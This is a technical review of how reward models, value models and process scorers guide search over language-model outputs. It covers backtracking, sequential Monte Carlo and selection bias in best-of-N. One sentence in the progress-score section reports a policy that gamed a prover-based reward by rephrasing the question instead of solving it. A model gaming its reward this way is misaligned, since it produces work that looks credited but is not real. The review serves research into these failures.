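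Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS on all three tasks, which the theory would not predict, since controlled decoding is the only method here that targets the policy's own value. Evidently, a correct target isn't enough if the scorer learns it badly, and a score that training leaves undetermined can still be useful if the network happens to generalize sensibly. Best-of-10, which uses the reward model only on the kind of text it was trained to score, beat every form of prefix guidance on two tasks, but it takes more computation. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a small reward model, PARGS takes about 1.5 times the computation of generating a single answer, while best-of-10 takes ten times.

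### One search with two scorers

A cleaner test is to run the same search twice, scoring prefixes with a reward model in one run and a value model in the other. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) did this with models from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model predicts the return from a prefix, which is the final reward minus penalties for drifting from the original policy. Developers normally discard the value model after training, but Liu and colleagues used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, with up to 50 rounds of search per token.

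In the main task, the policy had to continue a negative opening with positive text. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier supplied the reward during training. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Procedure | Scorer | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-N | Value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
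| Best-of-N | Reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Tree search | Reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search | Value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

In tree search, the value model outperformed the reward model by 5.7 points and produced more fluent but slightly less varied text. The reward model still helped a great deal as a value function, so its scores for unfinished text were informative. Sentiment is an easy case for a reward model because half of a cheerful sentence usually sounds cheerful.

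In a chatbot task, tree search guided by the reward model earned an average reward of 1.700, compared with 1.718 without search and 1.753 with tree search guided by the value model. The same reward model scored the finished answers, so using it to guide the search lowered even its own final scores. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues give no error margins.

The value model's advantage has two proposed explanations: it trained on partial text, and it trained on this particular policy. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

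The best-of-N results show the opposite weakness, a value model that misjudges finished text. Using it to choose among finished texts was no better than not choosing, while using the reward model added 20 points. PPO doesn't train the value model to match the reward on finished text, so its score on that text is as poorly determined as a reward model's score on a prefix. A value model can therefore safely serve as both reward and value function only if its training also covered finished answers.

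### Correct steps and promising steps

A process reward model trained to judge step correctness has labels on prefixes, but those labels mark whether the steps so far are correct, while a search needs to estimate how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer from there. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding p(0) + p(4) for a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 with leading coefficient 1, three of whose roots are 1, 2 and 3. One correct way to start is to call the fourth root r and write p(x) = (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−r). Then p(0) is 6r, p(4) is 24 − 6r, and the sum is 24. Another is to write p(x) = x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d and set up an equation for each known root, but this gives three equations in four unknowns, and many policies would get stuck there. A perfect judge of correctness would give both openings full marks. It would also mark down an error that the policy was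 about to fix.

Correctness scores also tend to fall as an answer gets longer. If the scorer gives each step a 95% chance of being right, the product of those chances is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.36 after twenty, even if every step is correct. The drop matters little in a beam search, which compares prefixes with the same number of steps, but a tree search compares nodes at different depths and would tend to favour the shallow ones.

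Chen and colleagues compared scorers on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with marked errors. A PRM trained on correctness detected errors in the early steps better than a value model did, but the value model was better in the late steps. Their own scorer, BiRM, which adds a correctness score to a weighted value, beat both throughout.

The value model is weak at detecting early errors partly because it is defined to predict whether the final answer will be correct. After an early error, the policy has many steps left to correct it, so the value may rightly stay high. An error near the end usually makes the final answer wrong, so a wrong step and a low value coincide. A value model can therefore fail an error-detection test while predicting success accurately. The PRM's definition does not explain its weakness on late steps. A likely cause is that late steps depend on more of the preceding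 text, which makes them harder to check.

Accuracy in actual searches is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained an outcome scorer, which learns a value for every prefix, and a step-correctness scorer on solutions from the same policies. They used each one for best-of-128 and for beam search with 100 samples per step:

| Task and policy | Best-of-128, outcome | Best-of-128, correctness | Beam, outcome | Beam, correctness | Beam, BiRM |
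|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 84.1% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.1% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 53.9% | 55.1% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 41.5% | 42.5% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 46.1% |

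On GSM8K, the correctness scorer was as good as or slightly better than the outcome scorer at choosing finished answers, but it was worse at guiding the search with all three policies. We would expect this if error-free steps are often unpromising. But on the harder MATH problems, the correctness scorer was slightly better at both. This may be because values are harder to learn when few solutions succeed, and a well-learned correctness score can be more useful than a badly learned value.

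The combined score did best in every beam search in the table, beating the better of the other two by 0.1 to 3.8 points. The weight on the value had a separate setting for each policy and test set, ranging from 1.0 to 3.5, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

### Good prefixes with low scores

A scorer can overrate or underrate text's chance of leading to a correct answer, and which error matters more depends on whether the scorer serves as a reward or a value function. Best-of-N returns only one answer, so overrating a wrong answer can make it return that answer, but it can still succeed if some correct answers are underrated. Beam search permanently discards low-scoring prefixes, so underrating a promising prefix can lose a correct answer.

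Lee and colleagues argue that automatically labelled PRMs give too many of these low scores. In one GSM8K problem about a triathlon, the PRM scored two correct steps at 0.657 and 0.648 and two wrong ones at 0.710 and 0.661, so a narrow beam would have kept the wrong steps. Their token-supervised value model (TVM), which is trained on success rates averaged over solutions with the same opening, scored a correct step at 0.777 and the wrong ones at most 0.448.

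Both models then scored about 338,000 finished solutions. Depending on the threshold, the TVM accepted 8 to 14 percentage points more of the correct solutions than the PRM. The share of accepted solutions that were correct differed by no more than one percentage point between the two models.

This difference should matter more for guiding than for choosing, and the accuracies agree. The PRM here is Math-Shepherd, the policies are fine-tuned on extra mathematics, and the beam search draws 40 samples per step and keeps ten:

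| Task and policy | Best-of-256, PRM | Best-of-256, TVM | Beam, PRM | Beam, TVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 88.6% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 44.4% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 45.0% |

In the reward role, the two scorers are nearly equal, and in one case the PRM is ahead. In the value role, the TVM does better in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Someone who tested them only with best-of-N would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

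The cause is less certain than the effect. Lee and colleagues blame labels that mark a whole step as wrong when only its last few tokens are. But beam search scores a step at its end, when those tokens have already been generated and a low score is correct. The labels could still cause misjudgments indirectly, by training the network to give low scores to similar text elsewhere.

### Scoring progress

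Even an accurate value has a drawback in a narrow beam, because it mixes the quality of the latest step with the quality of everything before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose to score a step partly by its progress, which is the change it makes in the chance of success:

progress = value after the step − value before the step

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. In the paper's worked example, the beam holds two prefixes with values of 0.60 and 0.30, and the policy writes three next steps from each:

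| Starting prefix | Value after each step | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First (0.60) | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| Second (0.30) | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

Ranking by value keeps the steps that lead to 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first prefix, even though the step to 0.55 lowered that prefix's value. Ranking by progress instead keeps the steps that lead to 0.70 and 0.50, one from each prefix.

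If the values are correct and the policy finishes both surviving prefixes, progress is the worse rule. The chance that at least one answer is right is 86.5% with the first pair and 85% with the second, which progress selects. Any benefit must come later in a longer search, where keeping a second approach leaves more options to choose from. Subtraction also removes errors that the scorer makes equally before and after a step. For example, if all three values on the first approach are 0.15 too high, their progress scores are still correct.

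Setlur and colleagues therefore guide the search by value plus a weighted progress score. Their term for a scorer trained to predict progress is "process advantage verifier."

Progress can be measured under a different policy from the one doing the search, called the prover. A policy that almost always fails has values near zero before and after every step, so measurements under it show almost no progress. A very strong prover also shows little progress, because it succeeds from anywhere and its values stay high even after a step that only restates the question. In a reinforcement learning experiment that used a strong prover's values as rewards, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solve it.

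A convenient prover is the base policy with best-of-K and a perfect judge, which turns a success rate of V into 1 − (1 − V)^K. The formula shows how the useful K depends on the difficulty of the problem:

| Effect of the step on the base policy's success | Progress, K = 1 | Progress, K = 4 | Progress, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| From 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
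| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |

In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked best among the values from 2 to 32. Separate models can also serve as provers, and they needn't be stronger than the policy. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion one. The paper gives a reason in a theorem that puts a lower bound on how much a policy improves in one reinforcement learning update. The bound is higher when the prover's progress scores vary more across the policy's possible steps, and lower when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good. The theorem assumes exact values and concerns training, so it supports the choice of prover in a search only by analogy.

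On MATH, beam search with progress scores was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, for policies of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search also needed less computation, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the abstract and 5 to 10 according to a later passage. This comparison changes both the search method and the scorer. A more direct one used beam search with and without the progress term, and the version with it needed about an eighth of the computation. That version also had higher coverage, as expected if the progress term keeps more varied prefixes in the search. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points, and matched the accuracy of the outcome reward alone with about a sixth of the samples.

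The progress scores came from an additional trained network, so part of the improvement may come from having a second model score each prefix. An outcome reward model still supplied the value term and chose the final answer, so one model filled both roles, with the progress scores correcting its guidance of the search. One could isolate the benefit of progress by computing it from the outcome model alone, as the score for the next prefix minus the score for the current one.

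## When is search with a shared scorer exact for its own reward?

A scorer's errors on prefixes add no harm beyond that caused by its errors on finished answers when two conditions hold. The search must sample each next step instead of keeping the top-scored ones, and the scorer must be consistent, meaning that its score for a prefix equals the average of its scores for the possible next steps, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In other searches, errors on prefixes usually do additional harm.

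### Scores that cancel

Let S(x) be the score of a prefix x, which must not be negative, and let A(x) be the weighted average of the scores one step later. The program draws the next step s with probability

base(s | x) × S(x followed by s) / A(x)

Dividing by A(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer y passes through the prefixes x₀ (the question alone), x₁, x₂ and so on, so the program writes it with probability

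P(y) = base(y) × S(x₁)/A(x₀) × S(x₂)/A(x₁) × … × S(y)/A(last prefix)

If the scorer is consistent, A(x) equals S(x) at every prefix. Each numerator then cancels the next denominator, which leaves

P(y) = base(y) × S(y) / S(x₀)

The scores of the intermediate prefixes drop out, so the program samples exactly from the base model's distribution tilted by the scores of the finished answers. In this sense, the search is exact for its own reward.

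The earlier algebra question, where four of the ten solutions are correct, illustrates the cancellation. The base model starts by factoring with probability 0.6. The score is 0.5 after factoring and 0.4 for the question alone, so the program starts by factoring with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. If it chooses the remaining steps the same way, it writes each of the four correct solutions with probability 0.25 and never writes a wrong one. The formula gives the same result directly. Each correct solution has base probability 0.1 and reward 1, so its probability is 0.1 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

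Now suppose the scorer gives a score of 1 to one of the wrong solutions that guess a root. To stay consistent, it must raise the score for guessing from 0 to 0.5, for factoring from 0.5 to 0.67, and for the question from 0.4 to 0.5. Each of the five solutions with a score of 1 then has probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so a fifth of the program's answers are wrong. The search still matches the scores exactly, and comparing the scores with one another cannot reveal the mistake because every average is correct.

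A consistent scorer's leaf scores determine all its prefix scores, so its value error at any prefix is the average of its reward errors at the leaves below it. The only remaining error is the difference between the scorer's reward and the true reward, which consistency does not correct.

The consistency condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Doubling every score at one depth violates it but changes no probabilities, because they depend only on the relative scores of the possible next steps. For graded rewards and the tilt exp(r/β), the derivation holds if S estimates the average of exp(r/β) instead of the average reward.

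The cancellation also depends on sampling. Beam search can fail even with exact values, as the earlier prefixes A and B showed, and sampling sometimes does much better. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which all strings of zeros and ones are equally likely. In a 20-symbol version, a string has a reward of 1 if its first symbol and last ten symbols are all 0, 1/512 if it starts with 1, and 0 otherwise. For the first ten steps, every prefix that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512, and every prefix that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1024. A beam of up to 512 prefixes therefore fills with strings that start with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512, while sampling gets at least 1/3 on average. On other problems, beam search gets a higher reward than sampling. Taking the maximum also biases the chosen score upwards, which is a separate problem.

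### How small errors grow

Without consistency, every prefix on the way to an answer leaves behind a factor of S(x)/A(x):

P(y) = base(y) × S(y)/S(x₀) × the product of S(x)/A(x) over all the prefixes before y

These factors can compound. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with their strings of a, b and c, which are correct if they contain no c. Their flawed scorer multiplies a prefix's true value by 1 + ε if the last letter is an a, and otherwise gives the true value. The right distribution has equal shares of a and b, but with the flawed scorer, the program writes an a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at every position, which is 52.4% if ε is 0.1.

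In a string of 100 letters, the average number of a's rises only from 50 to 52.4, but the program writes the string of 100 a's about 105 times too often and the string of 100 b's about 131 times too rarely. Total variation distance measures the overall error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is about 0.06 for 10 letters, 0.19 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000. It grows in proportion to ε√H for strings of H letters until it approaches 1.

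All these strings are still correct, because the scorer gives 0 to any prefix containing a c. The amplified error distorts how often each answer appears, which matters if the user wants variety or a faithful sample, but it doesn't reduce accuracy in this example.

Two of Rohatgi and colleagues' propositions show how much consistency helps. Suppose every score is within a factor κ of the true value, above or below. For an arbitrary scorer, they prove that the total variation distance is at most

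H × √(2 log κ)

plus a small error from the sampling procedure. For a consistent scorer, the factor H disappears. If κ is 1.01 and answers have 100 steps, the first bound is 14, which is no guarantee at all, and the second is 0.14. A comparison of upper bounds can't prove that errors really grow with length, but the letter strings show that they do. The proof for consistent scorers uses only the errors on finished answers, as the cancellation suggests.

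A second example shows that scores can contain useful information and still give no guidance. The base model generates zeros and ones with equal probability, the reward is the share of ones, and the tilt is strong enough that the correct distribution has 73% ones. The scorer gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last symbol. Its scores are all within a factor of 2 of the true values, but the two possible next symbols always get the same score, so the program samples as if it had no scorer and generates 50% ones.

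Delays like this are plausible in real reasoning, where a mistake may not become obvious until the next line. By then, a program that only moves forward has already kept the mistaken step.

### Letting the program go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' own algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), lets the program erase steps. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of possible answers, starting from the question. Each move has the following parts:

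1. With probability 1/2, the program stays where it is. This pause only serves the mathematical analysis.
2. Otherwise, it gives the parent prefix a weight equal to the current prefix's score. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the base model's probability times the score after that step.
3. It picks one of these neighbours in proportion to the weights. Picking the parent erases the latest step.

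After a fixed number of moves, the program returns the current text if it is a finished answer and otherwise starts again.

In the long run, the walk visits finished answers y in proportion to base(y) × S(y), even if the scores higher in the tree are inconsistent. This is because the weights match in both directions. If we multiply all the weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix, the link between any parent and child has weight base(child) × S(child) from either end. A random walk with such weights visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links, and a finished answer has only one link, with weight base(y) × S(y).

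When the walk moves, it goes back with probability S(x)/(S(x) + A(x)), which is always 1/2 for a consistent scorer. If the scorer rates a prefix at 0.8 but its continuations at 0.4 on average, the walk goes back two times in three. VGB uses a delayed score in the same way. In the example with zeros and ones, the program erases a newly written 0 with probability 65% and a newly written 1 with probability 41%, although the scores did not help choose between them.

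The method generalises a 1989 random walk by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, who used it to sample solutions to problems such as logical formulas, with only rough counts of the solutions each partial assignment allowed. A value naturally extends such a count to a base model that assigns some continuations higher probability than others.

### Exact rewards at the leaves

The first of the two main theorems about VGB assumes that the program knows the exact reward of every finished answer, and that every prefix score is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then gets within any chosen distance δ of the right distribution, in a number of moves that grows roughly as

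H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

Value errors therefore slow the search without making it less accurate. If the scores can be off by a factor of 2, the bound on the number of moves is 16 times the bound for perfect scores.

A run may stop at an unfinished answer, and the theorem guarantees a finished one only with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Repeating the walk until it succeeds takes on the order of H³ moves in total, compared with H steps for sampling without backtracking. Rohatgi and colleagues note that longer pauses at finished answers would reduce the H³ to H², which they suspect is a lower limit for algorithms of this type.

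With a shared scorer, the program has no exact reward, so VGB converges to the distribution defined by the scorer's leaf scores. If those scores are within a factor of κ of the true rewards, the probability of any answer is off by at most a factor of κ², however long the answer is. No algorithm could reach the true distribution from the scores alone, because two problems with different true rewards can have the same scores.

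The letter strings illustrate the difference. The flawed scorer, with ε = 0.1, also favours finished strings that end in an a. The table gives the total variation distance from the right distribution, assuming that VGB runs long enough to converge:

| Letters | Sampling without backtracking | VGB, flawed scorer throughout | VGB, exact reward for finished strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
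| 100 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

Backtracking stops the error from growing with length, and the exact reward removes the remaining error. That reward could come from a real checker, such as a program's tests, but the checker would then be a second scorer.

The second theorem doesn't require an exact reward, only that the ratios between scores and true values are moderate on average. Its guarantee is weaker: with high probability over answers drawn from the right distribution, VGB's probability of writing the answer is lower than the answer's probability under that distribution by at most a factor proportional to H. Best-of-N can make up for this by drawing proportionally more samples from VGB, if a reward is available to rank them. The bound on the number of moves is also much worse, growing with the fifth power of H.

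Even this average is hard to guarantee by training. It is taken over answers from the right distribution, whereas developers usually train scorers on answers from the base model, which may include very few good ones. It also concerns ratios, whereas squared error measures differences. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a scorer can have tiny errors and still be a poor guide. In their example, only one string of 40 zeros and ones is correct, and the scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to 20 symbols and the true value to longer ones. No score is wrong by more than one in a million. Yet the program gets no guidance for the first 20 symbols, and would have to try on the order of a million prefixes to find one that scores above 0.

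### Experiments with backtracking

In most of their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small neural networks on the outcomes of completions and used them to guide both VGB and sampling without backtracking. They stopped VGB at the first finished answer it reached. This saves time, but the theorems don't cover it.

On strings of 5 to 10 letters, with exact rewards at the end, VGB matched the correct distribution more closely than sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. The number of moves grew roughly with the square of the length when the scorer had plenty of training data, and appeared to grow considerably faster when the scorer had little.

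A second task also had a delayed score. The strings came in blocks of four or five symbols, and the last symbol of each block showed whether the earlier ones were right. To score a block before that symbol, a network would have to learn whether a sum is odd or even, which is known to be hard for neural networks. A program that can't go back would guess each block right only half the time, so it would get ten blocks right about once in 1,000 attempts. Once the networks had learned the easy positions, VGB found correct strings in less time than sampling without backtracking, and its lead grew with the number of blocks.

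The most informative test used a language model trained on sequences of matching brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues picked an opening that the model rarely completed correctly and drew 3,000 completions with each method. They used learned scores for both prefixes and finished strings, so the test was close to a search with a shared scorer, although each length had its own small network.

| Method | Steps per answer | Correct | Different correct answers |
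|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Sampling without backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Backtracking raised accuracy by 35 points here, so inconsistent scores can reduce accuracy as well as variety. Keeping the best candidate for each token was about as accurate as VGB but produced very few different answers, and with 32 candidates all the correct answers were the same string. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by four-fifths. These results come from one opening. Step counts are only roughly comparable between methods, because a step is a move for VGB but a sampled candidate for the best-of methods.

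Rohatgi and colleagues checked whether opening brackets fell in the right places on 12 difficult prefixes with exact rewards at the end. VGB had a lower error than sampling without backtracking on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. With momentum, VGB lost this advantage.

Results with an ordinary language model were more mixed. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function, again with exact rewards at the end. VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths, but it did no better on the types of object in the tests and produced about as many different tests.

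The same model also had to write a sentence without the letter e, and on its own it succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. A common method forbids every token that contains an e, but this can force the model into odd text, such as a sample that mentioned "hamburgars". VGB used a crude scorer that gives 0 to any text with an e and scores all other text by length alone. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences to be more coherent than those produced by forbidding tokens.

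### Scorers that are consistent by construction

A pair of language models can provide a scorer that is always consistent. Take the base model and a tuned version of it. Start with a score of 1 for the question, and after each step multiply the score by

tuned model's probability of the step / base model's probability of the step

When we average the next scores with the base model's probabilities as weights, those probabilities cancel, leaving the current score times the sum of the tuned model's probabilities. That sum is 1, so the average equals the current score. The scorer is therefore consistent whatever the tuned model has learned, as long as the base model gives some probability to every step the tuned model might take. Researchers call such a scorer an implicit value function because nobody trains it to predict values directly.

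*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) expresses the same quantity as a reward, equal to β times the sum of the token-by-token differences between the two models' log-probabilities. Dividing this reward by β and exponentiating the result recovers the product of ratios. Taking the logarithm of the product breaks its consistency, so a program that samples in proportion to the log-ratio loses the guarantee.

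The base model's probability times the ratio is the tuned model's probability, so sampling with the product is the same as sampling from the tuned model directly. The search can't improve on that model, but it also doesn't amplify any errors. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why implicit values guided sampling better than explicitly trained values in earlier experiments.

An implicit scorer is more useful when two small models guide a larger one, but it is then no longer consistent. The cancellation requires the large model's probabilities in the denominator, but the scorer uses a small model's. The factors S(x)/A(x) therefore reappear wherever the large and small models assign different probabilities to the next step.

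Consistency is also not evidence that a reward is good. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points out that, under mild conditions, any two language models define an implicit reward in this way. If the second model is worse than the first, the reward favours worse answers even though it is consistent.

The paper also warns that tokens with very low probabilities distort the raw log-ratios. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 30% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 0.7. Sampling corrects for this by multiplying the ratio by the base model's tiny probability, but a search that ranks candidates by their ratios does not.

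*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) measures how well an implicit scorer finds mistakes on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. The scorer's average F1 score was only 23.8 out of 100 using the log-ratio of the whole prefix, and 25.4 using only the current step. A low score at finding errors doesn't prove that the scorer's values are bad, but it does show that guaranteed consistency doesn't ensure good judgement.

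### Correcting the errors with many samples

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects inconsistent scores without erasing steps. It writes many partial answers, called particles, in parallel. After each step it weights each particle, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use learned prefix scores, which they call twist functions, for the weights. They show that the best possible twist functions satisfy the consistency condition, up to a constant at each depth.

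The weights have a simple form if each particle draws its next step in proportion to base probability times score. Until the last step, a particle's weight is then

A(x) / S(x)

where x is the prefix before the new step. This is the inverse of the factor that an inconsistent scorer leaves behind, so the weights cancel the amplified error. For a consistent scorer all the weights are 1, and the program has nothing to correct.

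In the letter strings with ε = 0.1, a particle gets a weight of 0.95 if its previous letter was an a and 1.05 if it was a b. Resampling removes the excess of a's almost as fast as the flawed scores create it.

The last step has another factor, the exact reward of the finished answer divided by its learned score. This factor corrects errors in the learned score of the finished answer, as the exact reward does in VGB. With a shared scorer, the learned score is also the reward, so the factor is 1. Resampling then removes the scorer's inconsistencies but not its errors about finished answers.

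With the exact reward, Zhao and colleagues' method also gives an unbiased estimate of the base model's average reward on the question, even if the twist functions are poor. But it samples answers only approximately from the target distribution, and it needs more particles when the twist functions are poor.

How many more depends on how far the scorer is from consistency. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, call the departure at each step the Bellman error. They prove that the computation sequential Monte Carlo needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps T if this error is at most of order 1/T, and that it can grow exponentially if the error is larger.

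This is because the differences multiply across steps, as before. If A(x) and S(x) can differ by a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the total drift can reach a factor of nearly 14,000. If they differ by a factor of at most 1.01 at each step, the total drift is at most about 2.7. Rohatgi and colleagues' first theorem sets no explicit limit on the error at each step, but it prevents the same drift by assuming that every score stays within a fixed factor of the true value.

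Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a stronger guarantee for sequential Monte Carlo, again with exact rewards at the leaves. If N is the number of particles, the total variation distance is at most

√(H² × C × (D + 1) / N)

where C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true value, and D measures the scorer's average error. Since the particles run in parallel, the running time grows with H, compared with at least H² for VGB. The guarantee still asks for a great deal of computation. With 20 steps, C = 2 and a perfect scorer, it takes 80,000 particles to bring the distance down to 0.1.

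Part of that computation is needed because the basic algorithm draws each particle's next step from the base model and uses the scores only for resampling. Golowich and colleagues show that this algorithm needs on the order of √H particles even with perfect scores, although a single path would be enough if it used the scores to choose each step. They fix this by accepting or rejecting each new step according to its score.

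The theory was also tested on real language models. In an artificial task, which required a model with one prompt to write as if it had another, less accurate scores led to larger sampling errors, as predicted. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most problems. But scorers that were closer to the true values did not produce more correct answers, and often the less accurate ones did better. The theory therefore predicts how closely a search's samples match its target distribution, but on these problems that did not determine how often the search found the right answer.

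## How does picking the top score bias the estimate?

When a program returns the answer with the highest score, that score is usually too high, even if the scorer doesn't overrate answers on average. The scorer overrates some candidates by chance, and those candidates are more likely to win. This selection bias can arise wherever a search keeps its top-scored text, but it is easiest to see in a single round of best-of-N.

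### Lucky errors win

Write each candidate's score as

score = truth + error

where the truth is the candidate's true reward and the error averages zero for every candidate. Suppose two answers both have a true reward of 0.5, and the scorer gives each of them 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chances. At least one of them gets 0.6 three times in four, so the higher score averages 0.55. Each score is right on average, but the winner's is 0.05 too high.

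James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the highest. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any unbiased scorer. Call the answer with the highest score the winner and the answer with the highest true reward the best answer. Then

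winner's score − winner's truth ≥ winner's score − best answer's truth ≥ best answer's score − best answer's truth

The top-scoring answer scores at least as high as the best answer, and its true value is no higher than the best answer's. Its error (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best answer's error. The best answer's error averages zero, so the top-scoring answer's error averages zero or more.

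Researchers in reinforcement learning had met the problem earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and updates its estimates using the highest one at the next state. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

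ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ε = 0.1, the bias is 0.033 for two actions and 0.082 for ten. It is largest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so far ahead that the errors can't change which one scores highest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in robot navigation, where many moves are about equally useful, than in games, where few moves are good. Choosing among sixteen slightly different wordings of the same step from a language model is closer to the navigation case.

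The effect of the gap between candidates is clear from figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replace smaller overestimates in their original paper. They consider three options whose true values are equally spaced, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
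|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

### Sixteen candidates with normal errors

Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's answers to a question also vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring answer of 16 has an expected score 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean.

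Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this lead is real. The real share is

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error))

which is one half here. The winner's true reward is 1.25 above the mean on average, and its score overestimates it by the other 1.25. If m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the general formula is

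overestimate = m × Var(error) / √(Var(truth) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the overestimate always equals the real gain, and both grow slowly with N:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected truth | Truth of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

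Adding candidates still helps, even though the bias grows. But a noisier scorer gives higher scores to the answers it selects, while those answers are worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winner among 16 candidates has an expected score of 3.95 but an expected true value of only 0.79. Comparing the two scorers by their winners' scores would therefore favor the noisier one.

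### Scoring the winner a second time

A natural way to check the winner is to score it again with another model. Suppose the second scorer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the error correlation, meaning how far the two scorers err in the same direction on the same answer. The second scorer's expected error on an answer is then ρ times the first scorer's error. Since the first scorer overrates the winner by 1.25 on average, the second overrates it by

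1.25 × ρ

If the two scorers' errors are independent, the second scorer gives the winner an average score of 1.25, which is correct. If the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the average rises to 1.87. Using the same deterministic scorer twice on the same text makes ρ = 1 and gives 2.50 again, so the second score adds no information.

Suppose a system accepts an answer only if it scores at least 2. A winning answer that scored 2.5 will always pass a final check by the same scorer, even though there is only a 14% chance that its true reward is at least 2. An independent scorer with the same error size would pass it 27% of the time.

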